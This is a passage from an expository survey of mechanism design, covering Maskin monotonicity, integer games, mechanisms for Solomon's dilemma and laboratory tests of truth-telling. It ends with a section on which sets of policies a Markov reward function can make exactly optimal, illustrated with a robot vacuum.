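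The intermediate condition, that every equilibrium outcome be wanted, doesn't help Solomon, because he wants only one outcome in each state. It can help a designer who accepts more than one outcome in some states. Maskin and Sjostrom define F\*(θ) as the outcomes in F(θ) that the designer also wants in every state where they have not fallen in anyone's ranking. If F\*(θ) is empty in some state, as it is in both of Solomon's, no mechanism can meet the intermediate condition. If it is never empty, F\* is itself monotonic, and the designer can try to implement F\* instead of F.

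### Three participants and a whistle-blower

Monotonicity is almost sufficient when there are at least three participants. Maskin's theorem also requires no veto power, which means that if everyone, or everyone but one, ranks an outcome first, the designer must want it. Maskin points out that this holds automatically when people divide goods among themselves, because each wants the largest share and no two of them have the same favourite division. It can fail in voting, for example under the Borda count. Suppose two of three voters rank four candidates in the order b, a, c, d, and the third ranks a first and b last. With four points for first place and one for last, a gets 10 points and b gets 9, so a wins even though all but one of the voters rank b first.

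Maskin's theorem states that, with at least three participants, every rule that satisfies monotonicity and no veto power has a mechanism that fully implements it. He circulated the theorem without a complete proof in 1977 and published it in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999). Other economists supplied rigorous proofs in the 1980s. The proof uses a single construction that works for every such rule.

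A third customer, Carol, makes it possible to apply this mechanism to the energy example. (She is an addition to Maskin's version.)

| State | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking | Carol's ranking | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | coal, oil, gas, nuclear | oil |
| 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | coal, oil, gas, nuclear | gas |

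Each customer names a state, an energy source and a whole number from 1 to 3. The authority then follows three rules:

- **Unanimity.** If all three name the same state and the source wanted in it, the authority supplies that source.
- **Lone dissent.** If two agree on a state and a source and the third does not, the dissenter gets the source she names, as long as she would rank it no higher than the others' source in the state they claim. Otherwise, the authority supplies the others' source.
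- **Integer game.** In every other case, the authority adds the three numbers and divides by three. A remainder of 1 selects Alice, 2 selects Bob and 0 selects Carol, and the authority supplies whatever the selected customer named.

Suppose the true state is 2, but everyone says "state 1, oil". False agreements like this survived when the authority cut off anyone who disagreed. Now Alice, who ranks oil last in state 2, can act as a whistle-blower by asking for nuclear power. In state 1 she would rank nuclear power below oil, so the authority grants her request. She gets her favourite source, so the false agreement is not an equilibrium. Her objection is credible because it would have hurt her if the others had been telling the truth.

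The same test protects a true agreement. If the state is 1, Alice prefers gas to oil, but the authority refuses her request for gas because she would rank it above oil in the state the others claim. She could get coal or nuclear power, but she likes both less than oil. Bob and Carol can't gain by dissenting either, so telling the truth is an equilibrium.

Alice's objection in state 2 removes the false agreement but leaves the authority with nuclear power rather than gas. The integer game stops her lone dissent from being an equilibrium. While Alice dissents, Bob can also break with Carol, name oil and choose the number that selects him, which gets him his favourite source. Carol can then change her number to get coal, Alice can change hers to get nuclear power, and so on. If each customer chooses a definite message rather than randomising, the cycle can stop only when at least two of the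 three have their favourite source. By no veto power, the authority would then want that source too. Here no two customers share a favourite, so the cycle never stops, and the only equilibria are true agreements.

The general proof follows the same steps. If everyone names outcome a and state θ while the true state is θ′, the lone-dissent rule lets each participant i obtain exactly the outcomes in Lᵢ(a, θ). This agreement is an equilibrium only if Lᵢ(a, θ) is contained in Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every i. In that case, monotonicity implies that a is also a wanted outcome in θ′, so the false report does no harm.

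No veto power is sufficient here but not necessary. Without it, the whistle-blower's options can create a bad equilibrium. In one of Maskin's examples, three voters choose among a, b and c. The designer wants whichever of a and b a majority prefers, and also wants c if all three rank it first. Suppose two voters rank c first, and the third ranks the outcomes b, c, a. If the first two agree on a and claim a state in which the third would rank a above c, the third can blow the whistle and ask for c. Nobody then wants to deviate, so c is an equilibrium outcome even though the designer doesn't want it. Maskin and Sjostrom call c an awkward outcome and repair the mechanism by removing it from the whistle-blower's options.

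Maskin's mechanism works for many goals, but some need only a much simpler one. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) discusses his king-maker mechanism, in which one participant names another as king and the king chooses the outcome. Every equilibrium outcome is the favourite of someone other than the king-maker, and each such favourite can occur in equilibrium. No one has to report the state or choose a number. The guarantee holds for self-interested participants, but the same paper constructs a case in which it fails for strategically altruistic ones.

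### What is wrong with an integer game

The integer game removes bad equilibria by ensuring that someone always wants to name a different number. Participants who end up playing it therefore have no stable way to play, and the theory doesn't predict what they will do. Jackson's 1992 criticism covered these games too, and Glover applied it to contracts that leave a manager with no best choice.

A further problem with the version with numbers from 1 to 3 is that it can have a bad equilibrium when participants choose their numbers at random. Suppose the state is 2, Alice names nuclear power, Bob oil and Carol coal, and each picks a number at random with equal probabilities. Each is selected a third of the time whatever number they choose, so no one gains by changing their number. If each cares mainly about getting their favourite, copying another customer's message doesn't help either. In this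 equilibrium the authority supplies nuclear power, oil or coal, and never the gas it wants.

Maskin and Sjostrom describe a version that also rules out bad equilibria in which participants choose at random. Each participant names a positive whole number, and the highest number wins the integer game. Each also submits a list of objections in advance, one for every agreement the others might reach. A participant whose colleagues choose at random doesn't know which agreement he will face, but he can list the best permitted objection to each and name a number higher than any the others might use. He loses nothing by doing so, so the argument for definite choices also applies to random ones.

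This solution depends on an unlimited supply of numbers. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023) point out in *Direct Implementation with Evidence* that a participant has no best response to someone who might name any whole number, since a higher number always improves his chances. With a finite list of numbers, the random equilibrium can return. Maskin and Sjostrom use these mechanisms to find out which rules are implementable, not as realistic proposals, and expect designers to look for simpler mechanisms in particular applications.

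### Why two participants are harder

The designer can identify a lone dissenter when at least two others agree, but with only two participants, the designer can't tell who caused a disagreement. In the original energy example, if Alice says "state 1" and Bob says "state 2", either Alice is lying in state 2 or Bob is lying in state 1. The authority needs to choose an energy source that deters both lies. Coal works because Alice likes it less than gas in state 2 and Bob likes it less than oil in state 1.

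Such an outcome may not exist. If two people may have any strict rankings, and the designer never wants an outcome when both prefer another, full implementation is possible only for a dictatorship. Suppose a pair of messages leads to outcome x, and neither person could obtain outcome a by changing only their own message. In a state where both rank a first and x second, those messages would be an equilibrium, although both prefer a. So for every outcome, one of the two must be able to obtain it whatever message the other sends. The same person must be able to do this for every outcome. If Alice could always obtain a and Bob could always obtain b, there would be no equilibrium when Alice ranks a first and Bob ranks b first.

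Money and divisible goods make the problem easier because the designer has more ways to deter lies. Maskin and Sjostrom show that monotonicity is enough in an economy where two people exchange goods, if the designer never wants to leave either person with nothing.

### Moving in stages

The proof that monotonicity is necessary applies to Nash equilibrium, but a designer may be able to rely on a stricter equilibrium concept. In 1988 John Moore and Rafael Repullo studied mechanisms in which participants move in stages and play a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each participant's strategy is a best response at every stage, including stages the equilibrium never reaches. This rules out equilibria that rest on threats no one would carry out.

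Solomon can solve his problem this way if he can use money. Bag and Sabourian credit Glazer and Ma's 1989 work as the first formal treatment. *Programming and Verifying Subgame Perfect Mechanisms* analyses a multi-stage solution with fines. The example below instead uses a two-stage mechanism that Maskin and Sjostrom describe. Suppose the child is worth $100 to its mother and $40 to the impostor, and the women otherwise care only about money.

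Each woman first names the mother. If they name the same woman, she gets the child and nobody pays. If they disagree, Anna pays a $200 fine and can then buy the child for another $60. If she declines, Beth gets the child. Buying counts as evidence that Anna is the mother, and declining as evidence that Beth is. Beth receives $200 if this evidence supports her answer and pays $200 if it does not.

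Suppose Beth is the mother. After a disagreement, Anna would decline to pay $60 for a child worth $40 to her. Beth's gains, in dollars, are then:

| | Anna names Anna | Anna names Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Beth names Anna | 0 | −100 |
| Beth names Beth | 300 | 100 |

Beth does better by telling the truth in either case. Anna then tells the truth too, because a lie would cost her $200. If Anna is the mother, she would buy the child after a disagreement, so both women name her by the same reasoning. Solomon gets the outcome he wants in each state, and nobody pays or receives anything in equilibrium.

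If Beth is the mother, a false agreement that Anna is the mother fails because Beth can force a second stage that reveals how much Anna values the child. In a one-stage mechanism, Anna could have committed to buying the child regardless of how much she valued it, and Beth would have had no reason to object.

This solution determines who would pay more for the child rather than who the mother is. *A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes* objects that the impostor, perhaps distraught, may want the baby more. It also questions the usual assumption that a woman's willingness to pay doesn't depend on her wealth. If the impostor is rich and the mother is poor, the mechanism may give the child to the impostor.

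The fines also have to be final. If Anna is the mother and Beth falsely claims the child, the rules cost Anna $260 and Beth $200. Both women could save money by settling privately before Solomon collects, and if they expect to do so, the threat of a fine no longer works as a deterrent. Maskin and Sjostrom report that such renegotiation can make implementation much harder with two participants, but that the general positive results seem to hold in economic settings with three or more.

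Participants also have to anticipate the second stage correctly. Ponti (2000), in *Splitting the baby in two*, assumed instead that they reach equilibrium by gradual, evolutionary adjustment. He found that every mechanism then proposed for Solomon's problem failed to produce the right outcome under this assumption, and he offered an alternative.

Moore and Repullo called the strategy sets in their own general mechanisms "unconvincingly rich". Echenique and Núñez (2022), in *Price & Choose*, quote this remark and propose a simpler mechanism for two people who can exchange money. One person sets a price for every option, with prices that add up to zero, and the other chooses an option and pays its price to the first. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium selects an option with the highest total value.

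In Solomon's case, suppose Beth is the mother and Anna sets the prices. Anna charges Beth $50 for keeping the child and offers her $50 for giving it up. Beth gains $50 either way. Anna gains $50 if Beth keeps the child but loses $10 if Beth gives it up, because she then pays $50 for a child worth $40 to her. In equilibrium Beth keeps the child, because if she were going to give it up, Anna could do better by charging slightly less for keeping it, which would change Beth's mind. The child goes to the woman who values it most, but the mother has to pay the impostor $50, which Solomon is unlikely to have wanted.

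Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, describe a mechanism that doesn't use money. Suppose Caesar and Bibulus must choose a policy between 0 and 1, where Caesar wants it as low as possible and Bibulus as high as possible. Caesar proposes a set of policies. Bibulus either picks one of them or proposes another set at least as large, from which Caesar must pick. If Caesar proposes everything from 0 to 0.4, Bibulus proposes everything from 0.6 to 1, and Caesar picks 0.6. If Caesar proposes everything from 0 to 0.6, Bibulus picks 0.6. Caesar's best proposal is everything from 0 to 0.5, which leads to 0.5. In general, every equilibrium leads to a compromise that makes the less satisfied person as satisfied as possible, where a person's satisfaction is the share of all policies they like no better than the chosen one.

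A designer can also escape monotonicity by assuming that nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy, such as the bids of $1,000 and $0 in the painting auction. When an outcome rises in someone's ranking, it may remain an equilibrium outcome, but the strategy that supports it may become weakly dominated. In 1991 Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava used this to implement almost any rule with at least three participants and no veto power. But their mechanism includes endless sequences of strategies, each worse than the next, so a participant who abandons a bad strategy may never reach a good one. Later mechanisms for exchanging goods avoid this problem, but in one of them a participant's only reason to report his preferences truthfully is that the other participant might choose a strategy certain to leave her with nothing.

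### When knowledge is slightly imperfect

The solution with fines assumes that both women know who the mother is, that each knows the other knows, and so on without end. Economists call this common knowledge. In 2012 Philippe Aghion, Drew Fudenberg, Richard Holden, Takashi Kunimoto and Olivier Tercieux showed that if a multi-stage mechanism implements a non-monotonic rule, some arbitrarily small departure from common knowledge brings back a bad equilibrium.

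The Solomon example shows how this can happen. In the biblical story another baby has died during the night, so the women could be mistaken about whose child survived. Suppose each woman is equally likely to be the mother, and each forms an impression that is right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors. The child is worth $100 to Anna if it is hers and $40 if it is not.

Suppose both women always name Anna, whatever their impressions, and Anna would buy the child after any disagreement. Beth doesn't object, because an objection would cost her $200. Anna may be willing to pay the $60 price even if her own impression was that the child was Beth's. Beth never objects in this equilibrium, so Anna can't learn from experience what an objection means. She may suppose that Beth had the impression that the child was Anna's and named herself by mistake. Anna then has two equally reliable impressions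 that contradict each other, so she thinks there is a 50% chance that the child is hers. The child is worth $70 to her on average, which is more than the price, so she buys it.

Anna's reasoning is the same if the impressions are right 99.9999% of the time, because two contradictory impressions still cancel out. The bad equilibrium disappears only if the impressions are never wrong. Changing the price doesn't help, because at $80 Anna would decline after any disagreement, and both women could always name Beth instead.

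Banerjee and colleagues trace this fragility to the mathematical fact that a sequence of subgame-perfect equilibria in ever more accurate versions of a game need not approach a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the exact game. Novikov's survey presents the result as restoring monotonicity to its central place. A defender of multi-stage mechanisms can reply that Anna's inference is strange, since she takes Beth's claim to the child as evidence that the claim is false. The theorem establishes that the bad equilibrium exists, not that people would play it. But designers seek full implementation to avoid having to judge which equilibrium people would play.

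Some solutions don't require the participants to have complete information, including the one in *The second-price auction solves King Solomon's dilemma* (2011). In its basic two-woman case, the mother must value the child more than the impostor does, by at least some known amount.

### Settling for almost the right outcome

Another way around monotonicity is to accept a small chance of a wrong outcome. Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen, and separately Hitoshi Matsushima, studied this approach, called virtual implementation. With at least three participants, a designer can make that chance as small as she likes for almost any rule that depends on the participants' preferences, including their preferences over lotteries.

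To see why lotteries help, suppose that when Anna is the mother, Solomon aims for a lottery that gives the child to Anna with probability 98%, gives it to Beth with probability 1%, and has it cut in two with probability 1%. Compare this with a second lottery that gives the child to Anna with probability 99% and to Beth with probability 1%. If Anna is the mother, Beth prefers the first lottery, because she would rather see the child die than see Anna keep it. If Beth is the mother, she prefers the second, so the first has fallen in her ranking and monotonicity no longer forces Solomon to want it in both states. The general theorem would still need a third participant, and Solomon would have to accept a 1% chance of having the child cut in two.

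Abreu and Matsushima also found a way to avoid integer games. In outline, participants report the state many times, and each report has only a small effect on the outcome. Suppose there are 1,000 reports, each with a 0.1% chance of determining the outcome, and no one can gain more than $100 from a different outcome. A lie in one report is worth at most 10 cents. Participants have a reason to tell the truth in an initial report because there is a small chance that it will affect the outcome directly. A fine slightly above 10 cents for the first person to contradict these initial reports is enough to deter a lie in the next report, then in the one after that, and so on.

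With such small fines, this approach can even implement a rule exactly. Participants don't have to settle on an equilibrium. Each only has to avoid strategies that are clearly worse once others have ruled out their own such strategies. But this may take many rounds of reasoning. Glover's contract with a middle output level needed two, while this example could need about 1,000, and a participant who doubts that others will reason that far may not do so either.

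### Finite mechanisms

*Maskin Meets Abreu and Matsushima* (2022), by Yi-Chun Chen, Takashi Kunimoto, Yifei Sun and Siyang Xiong, combines Maskin's condition with Abreu and Matsushima's tools. It shows that when lotteries and payments are allowed and the rule selects one outcome in each state, monotonicity is both necessary and sufficient for full implementation by a finite mechanism, even if participants can randomize their choices. In equilibrium there are no payments and no unwanted outcomes, and the payments that deter lies can be as small as the designer likes. Because the rules are monotonic, the mechanism also withstands small departures from common knowledge. It therefore answers Jackson's objection without relying on subgame-perfect equilibrium, but it doesn't help with goals such as Solomon's, which are not monotonic.

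Banerjee and colleagues use evidence to reach some of those goals. In their example, a government must decide whether to allow a building project, make it smaller or scrap it, depending on whether the environmental threat is low, medium or high. The builder always wants the largest project and an environmental group always wants none. Their rankings don't change with the threat, so monotonicity would force the same decision at every threat level. As in the energy example, heavy penalties for disagreement would achieve only partial implementation.

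What the two can prove does change with the state. If the threat is medium or high, the builder has evidence that it is not low. If it is high, both can prove that. When the threat is medium, the builder would like to claim that it is low, and only the builder's evidence can refute this. The group would like to claim that it is high, and nobody can refute that. But if the threat were high, the group could prove it, so the group's claim is suspect without proof.

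In their mechanism, each participant only names a state and presents evidence. Its payments remove these kinds of lies one after another, and in equilibrium no one pays anything. It works with two participants, even if they choose at random, and uses no integer game. When participants can present all their evidence at once, such a mechanism exists for any rule that prescribes different outcomes only in states where someone's available evidence differs. The builder's evidence therefore allows the government to treat a medium threat differently from a low one, even though the builder would prefer to hide it.

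## Laboratory tests of mechanisms with and without extra equilibria

Full implementation is worth paying for only if people would otherwise settle on an unwanted equilibrium. Sefton and Yavaş report that in experiments on coordination games where the better equilibrium is also the riskier one, subjects tend to play the equilibrium that is worse for everyone. The game between Winter's two workers has this structure when bonuses are low.

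A bidder in a second-price auction doesn't face that risk, because a truthful bid is a best response to anything her rivals do. It is less obvious that people would ever reach the bad equilibria of such a mechanism. Much of the experimental evidence comes from the pivotal mechanism, a close relative of the auction.

### How a tie can hide the best strategy

Edward Clarke proposed the pivotal mechanism in 1971 for decisions about public projects. Each person reports what the project is worth to them after their share of the cost, using a negative number if they would rather not have it. The project goes ahead if the reports add up to more than zero. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the size of the others' combined reports. Telling the truth is weakly dominant, as in the auction, because a person's report can affect whether they pay the tax but not how large it is.

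Suppose a street lamp is worth $5 to Dana and $4 to her neighbour Eli. If both tell the truth, they get the lamp and neither pays a tax, because either report alone would have been enough. If both report −$10, they don't get it. Dana could get the lamp only by reporting more than $10, and she would then pay a $10 tax for something worth $5 to her. Eli can't gain by changing his report either, so this is a Nash equilibrium, although both of them want the lamp.

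If Eli reports −$10, Dana gets nothing whether she reports −$10, zero or her true $5. If he truthfully reports $4, any report above −$4 gets her the lamp with no tax. Whatever Eli reports, many of her false reports do as well as the truth. She can see the advantage of the truth only by comparing outcomes across many of Eli's possible reports. If she learns by trial and error instead, she has no reason to change after a round in which −$3 earned her as much as $5 would have.

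### The 2006 experiment

Saijo and colleagues use the term "secure implementation" for mechanisms in which truth-telling is a dominant strategy and no Nash equilibrium gives an unwanted outcome. One example is a Groves mechanism, a generalisation of Clarke's, for people with single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has an ideal amount of something and is less satisfied the further the actual amount is from it.

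For example, Dana wants the office thermostat at 18 degrees and Eli wants it at 22. Each loses, in dollars, the square of the distance between the actual temperature and their ideal. The rule sets the temperature at the average of their reports and charges each person the square of the distance between that temperature and the other's reported ideal. If both are truthful, the temperature is 20 and Dana loses 4 + 4 = $8. If she reports 16 instead, the temperature is 19 and she loses 1 + 9 = $10. In general, a report that is wrong by d degrees costs her d²/2 dollars more than a truthful one, whatever Eli reports. The same holds for Eli, so truthful reporting is strictly dominant for both and there is only one equilibrium.

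*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and colleagues, 2006) compared a pivotal mechanism, which has many Nash equilibria, with a "secure" mechanism, a Groves mechanism with single-peaked preferences, which has only one. Subjects played in pairs and had detailed payoff tables. They played dominant strategies clearly more often in the secure mechanism. According to *The pivotal mechanism revisited* (Gantner, Höchtl and Sausgruber, 2011), everyone played a dominant strategy in 50% of outcomes in the pivotal mechanism and 81% in the secure one.

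Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, concluded from these results that the secure mechanism worked and the pivotal mechanism did not. Gantner and colleagues thought the same results made the pivotal mechanism look much better, because it had done far worse before. In an earlier experiment, which Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac published in 2000, fewer than 10% of subjects reported their true values, and the subjects showed no tendency to improve.

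### Other explanations for the difference

Untruthful reports in the pivotal mechanism may be mistakes, so the gap between 50% and 81% doesn't establish that subjects settled on bad equilibria. Saijo notes that people usually bid above their values in experiments with second-price auctions. Suppose two bidders value an object at $100 and $90 and each bids 20% too much. The winner bids $120 against $108 and pays $108 for something worth $100. That bidder would have done better to lose, so these bids are not an equilibrium, unlike the bids of $1,000 and $0 in the painting auction.

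Truth-telling may also be harder to recognise as the best choice in one mechanism than in the other. When Kawagoe and Mori added payoff tables to the abstract rules of the pivotal mechanism in 2001, nearly half of their subjects played the dominant strategy. Both groups in the 2006 experiment had such tables, so the tables alone can't explain the difference between them. But some tables are easier to read than others. In the thermostat's table, the truth is the only best reply to each of Eli's reports, while in the street lamp's table it always ties for best with many false reports.

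The two mechanisms also differ in how much a mistake costs. Being wrong by two degrees always costs Dana $2, whereas a false report about the lamp often costs her nothing. An experimenter can't fully separate this difference from the number of equilibria. If truth-telling is dominant for both people, and some lie costs Dana nothing when Eli tells the truth, then her lie and his truth form a second equilibrium. So for such a mechanism to have only one equilibrium, every lie must cost the liar money when the other person tells the truth.

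Saijo and colleagues prove that a rule that allows secure implementation must be non-bossy, meaning that nobody can change the outcome without also changing their own satisfaction. Since truth-telling is dominant under such a rule, any lie that changes the outcome hurts the liar. The second-price auction is bossy because the dealer who values the painting at $10 can bid $99 and make the collector pay $89 more, at no cost to himself. The 2006 result is therefore consistent with extra equilibria misleading people, but also with people making fewer mistakes when mistakes lose them money.

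In *Empirical strategy-proofness*, Velez and Brown (2019) make non-bossiness part of a theory of which bad equilibria are plausible. They count an equilibrium as plausible only if people could come close to it while making errors but still choosing better actions at least as often as worse ones. In the painting auction, a collector who allows for errors by the dealer never expects to do worse by bidding her true value of $100 than by bidding zero. She should then bid $100 at least as often as zero, which rules out an equilibrium in which she always bids zero. Velez and Brown conclude that when truth-telling is dominant, bad equilibria are plausible only if the rule is bossy and participants can rule out some of the preferences others might have. They find support for this in earlier experiments.

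A designer who guards against every Nash equilibrium may give up goals she could have reached. *Empirical bias of extreme-price auctions* (2019) calls that approach "unnecessarily pessimistic". It also warns that a designer who uses the plausibility test has to check equilibria in which people choose at random.

Making mistakes costly doesn't guarantee truthful behaviour either. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* describes a persistent tendency to shade bids even when truth-telling is strictly dominant, so ties can't be the whole explanation. In the 2006 experiment, about a fifth of the outcomes in the secure mechanism also involved someone who didn't play the dominant strategy.

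### A bad equilibrium that the workers prefer

The clearest evidence that people reach an unwanted equilibrium comes from a game that gives them a reason to prefer it. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) turned an abstract example that Rafael Repullo published in 1985 into an experiment about hiring. Two workers privately learn whether they are a beginner or an expert, and each reports one or the other. The reports determine their tasks and salaries. A third subject, the staffer, makes no choices but earns $5 if both reports are true, $3 if only one is and $1 if neither is.

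An expert always does better by telling the truth. A beginner's pay depends only on his colleague's report. He gets $4 if his colleague reports being an expert and $2 if his colleague reports being a beginner. By claiming to be an expert, he gives his colleague an extra $2 at the staffer's expense. Everyone telling the truth is therefore an equilibrium in dominant strategies, but so is everyone claiming to be an expert, and the workers earn more in the second equilibrium.

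Repullo's result implies that the designer can't avoid this by choosing a different mechanism, if she wants honesty to be an equilibrium whatever the workers know about each other. Any such mechanism has an equilibrium message for beginners and another for experts. When everyone else sends the expert's message, a beginner's own message is a best response, because it is his part of the honest equilibrium. The expert's message gives him the same payoff, since the outcomes are the same as in the original game, so it is also a best response. The unwanted equilibrium, in which everyone sends the expert's message, therefore remains.

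Brown and colleagues ran 14 sessions with 159 subjects at Texas A&M University in 2021. Each session had ten rounds after some practice, and subjects earned money from one randomly chosen round. The experimenters tried two partial remedies. The first was to change the labels. Some subjects chose between "Option A" and "Option B", while others had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert", which made a false report an explicit lie. The second was to let workers leave the question blank. A beginner whose colleague does so gets $4 for telling the truth and $2 for claiming to be an expert, so claiming expertise is no longer a dominant strategy. The table gives the share of beginners' choices that were false claims of expertise.

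| | Neutral labels | Explicit statements |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 80% | 35% |
| Two options or blank | 68% | 40% |

With neutral labels and two options, 16 of 24 workers acted as experts in all ten rounds, compared with only 4 of 24 with explicit statements. The change in wording substantially reduced false claims, although it did not change any dollar payoff. Adding only the blank option had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. That is a weak test of whether dominance matters, because workers with neutral labels rarely left the question blank. Brown and colleagues estimate that a false claim cost a beginner about 5 cents on average, out of average earnings of $3.69.

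Explicit wording is useful to a designer and easy to add, but it does not guarantee truthful choices. More than a third of beginners' choices were still false, and the wording works only on participants who dislike lying.

Subjects don't always find a profitable equilibrium by themselves. Gantner and colleagues put 80 subjects into groups of five that used the pivotal mechanism for ten rounds. Everyone knew everyone else's values. One project was worth −20 to each of three members and 40 to each of the other two. If everyone is truthful, the total is 20 and the project goes ahead. The three can block it without paying tax if each reports −60, the lowest number allowed. They seldom colluded without communication, even after practice, but they did when they could chat with members who had the same values, and increasingly so over time.

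The results may differ from those of the hiring game because a participant who acts alone here loses money. If only one of the three reports −60, she blocks the project and avoids a loss of 20, but she pays a tax of 40. In the hiring game, a beginner loses nothing if she is the only one who claims to be an expert. This explanation is only a conjecture, since the two experiments differ in many other ways. But it suggests that a designer should worry more about collusion when participants can talk to each other or lose nothing by attempting it alone.

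### Fines that provoke retaliation

Multi-stage mechanisms can remove bad equilibria in theory, but they rely on how people behave after an objection that should never occur. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) reports a laboratory test of Moore and Repullo's mechanism with buyers and sellers. The mechanism failed to produce truth-telling in a substantial number of cases even when both sides knew exactly what the good was worth, so the theorem about slightly imperfect knowledge can't account for those failures.

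Anger is part of the explanation. In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) studied mechanisms with an arbitration stage and large fines for lying or for calling in the arbitrator without good reason. They found that the fines led people to retaliate against those who had used arbitration legitimately.

Retaliation can be cheap in the Solomon example. Suppose Beth is the mother, Anna claims the child, and Beth objects. After paying her fine, Anna should decline to buy the child for $60, because it is worth only $40 to her. If she is angry enough to buy it anyway, she loses $20, while Beth loses the child and pays $200 instead of receiving $200, which leaves Beth with −$200 rather than $300. If Beth thinks the chance of retaliation is above 60%, she does better to agree to Anna's lie and get nothing. Both women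 would then name Anna, the false agreement that the fines were supposed to prevent.

Larger fines wouldn't necessarily help, since they give the liar more to be angry about and may also increase how much the person who objects could lose. Saijo also raises a more basic question, which is what legal basis a mechanism could have for penalising someone merely for naming a different number from everyone else. He also cites an emissions trading experiment in which another multi-stage mechanism, designed by Hal Varian, performed poorly.

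Fehr and colleagues responded by revising the theory to assume that people return kindness and unkindness. The revised theory explained the pattern they had observed, and they used it to design a new mechanism that achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency.

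## Which sets of policies can be exactly the optima of a reward

The people in those experiments had motives no designer had given them, such as anger or a dislike of lying. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, the learner has no motive except the reward and no other participants to respond to. A designer with a set of acceptable policies in mind can ask whether some reward function has exactly those policies as its optima.

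### States, actions and discounted reward

At each step, the system observes the current state of its environment and takes an action. It receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state, possibly at random. In the simplest case the reward function is Markov, which means that the reward depends on the current state and action but not on anything that happened earlier. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. A policy's score is its expected total discounted reward,

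V(π) = E[r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …].

If γ is 0.9, a policy that earns 1 at every step scores 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

Suppose a robot vacuum starts during the day, and day and night alternate regardless of what it does. In each period it can clean or stay in its dock, so it has four deterministic policies (policies that always take the same action in the same state). With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the daytime periods have a total weight of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26, and the nights have a total weight of about 4.74.

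### The equal criterion and the range criterion

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues studied which tasks a designer can express as a reward. In one version, a task is a set of acceptable deterministic policies. Under their equal criterion, every acceptable policy must be optimal and every other policy must score strictly less. Under their range criterion, acceptable policies may have different scores, but all must score within some ε of the optimum, and every other policy must score less than all of them.

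One of their examples has two states and two actions, and every policy is acceptable except the one that always takes the second action. The robot's owner, for instance, might accept anything except cleaning both day and night. To make "always dock" and "clean only by day" equally good, she has to give docking and cleaning the same reward by day. To make "always dock" and "clean only at night" equally good, she has to do the same at night. The robot's actions then make no difference to its score, so cleaning around the clock is optimal too, and no reward function satisfies the equal criterion.

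The range criterion allows her to rank the acceptable policies. If she pays 1 for docking and 0 for cleaning, the scores are:

| By day | At night | Acceptable? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | Dock | Yes | 10 |
| Dock | Clean | Yes | 5.26 |
| Clean | Dock | Yes | 4.74 |
| Clean | Clean | No | 0 |

All three acceptable policies are within 5.26 points of the optimum, and the unacceptable one is 10 points away. But a robot that maximises this reward never cleans. The owner said she would accept that, and the example depends on her having meant it.

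### Sets that no reward can match

Suppose instead that the owner wants the robot to clean exactly once every 24 hours, either by day or at night. Whatever the rewards are, the scores of the four policies satisfy

V(dock, dock) + V(clean, clean) = V(dock, clean) + V(clean, dock),

where each pair gives the action by day and then at night. Both sides add up the same four rewards with the same weights. The two unacceptable policies on the left therefore can't both score less than the two acceptable policies on the right. This rules out the range criterion as well as the equal one.

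Abel and colleagues use an example of this form to prove their main impossibility theorem, that for some environments and some sets of acceptable policies no Markov reward function satisfies the equal criterion. They prove the same for tasks that rank policies and for tasks that rank sequences of states and actions. Even if the designer changes the discount factor or how actions lead from one state to another, no Markov reward function satisfies the criterion in this example.

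A more familiar task, "always move in the same direction" on a grid, fails for the same reason. If always moving left and always moving up are both optimal, so is moving left from one square and up from the next. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the exact condition. A set of policies is the full set of optima for some reward function if and only if the designer can choose one or more permitted actions for each state such that the set consists of all policies that use only permitted actions. A reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others then has exactly this set as its optima. The rule assumes that every policy visits every state, since actions in a state that a policy never visits don't affect its score. It also follows that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because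 always playing rock would be optimal too.

The rule makes it possible to count the sets that a designer can match. The robot's four policies form 15 non-empty sets.

| Requirement | Sets for which some reward works |
|---|---|
| Equal criterion | 9 of 15 |
| Range criterion | 13 of 15 |
| All-optima requirement | 15 of 15 |

The share is much smaller in larger problems. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies and about 2.4 × 10²⁴ non-empty sets of them. Each state has seven possible sets of permitted actions, so the equal criterion can hold for only 7⁴ = 2,401 of these sets of policies.

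Another of Abel and colleagues' examples fails for a different reason. Two policies differ only in a state that the system never reaches, and the designer accepts one but not the other. For example, if no fire breaks out while the robot is in training, a policy of leaving the building during a fire gets the same score as a policy of blocking the exit. No reward can then meet any requirement based on scores, including the all-optima requirement, unless the designer treats policies that behave identically in training as the same policy. She may not want to if a fire could break out later.

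When no reward works because the desired policies link actions in different states, the designer can sometimes solve the problem by redefining the states. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that a simple procedure for constructing new states can resolve the counterexample. The vacuum's owner could have the night state record whether the robot cleaned during the day. She could then give a reward of 1 each night if the robot has cleaned exactly once since morning and 0 otherwise, so that cleaning by day and cleaning at night would both be optimal. But she has to know which facts about the past matter, and the number of states grows quickly if the state records many of them.

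### Finding a reward when one exists

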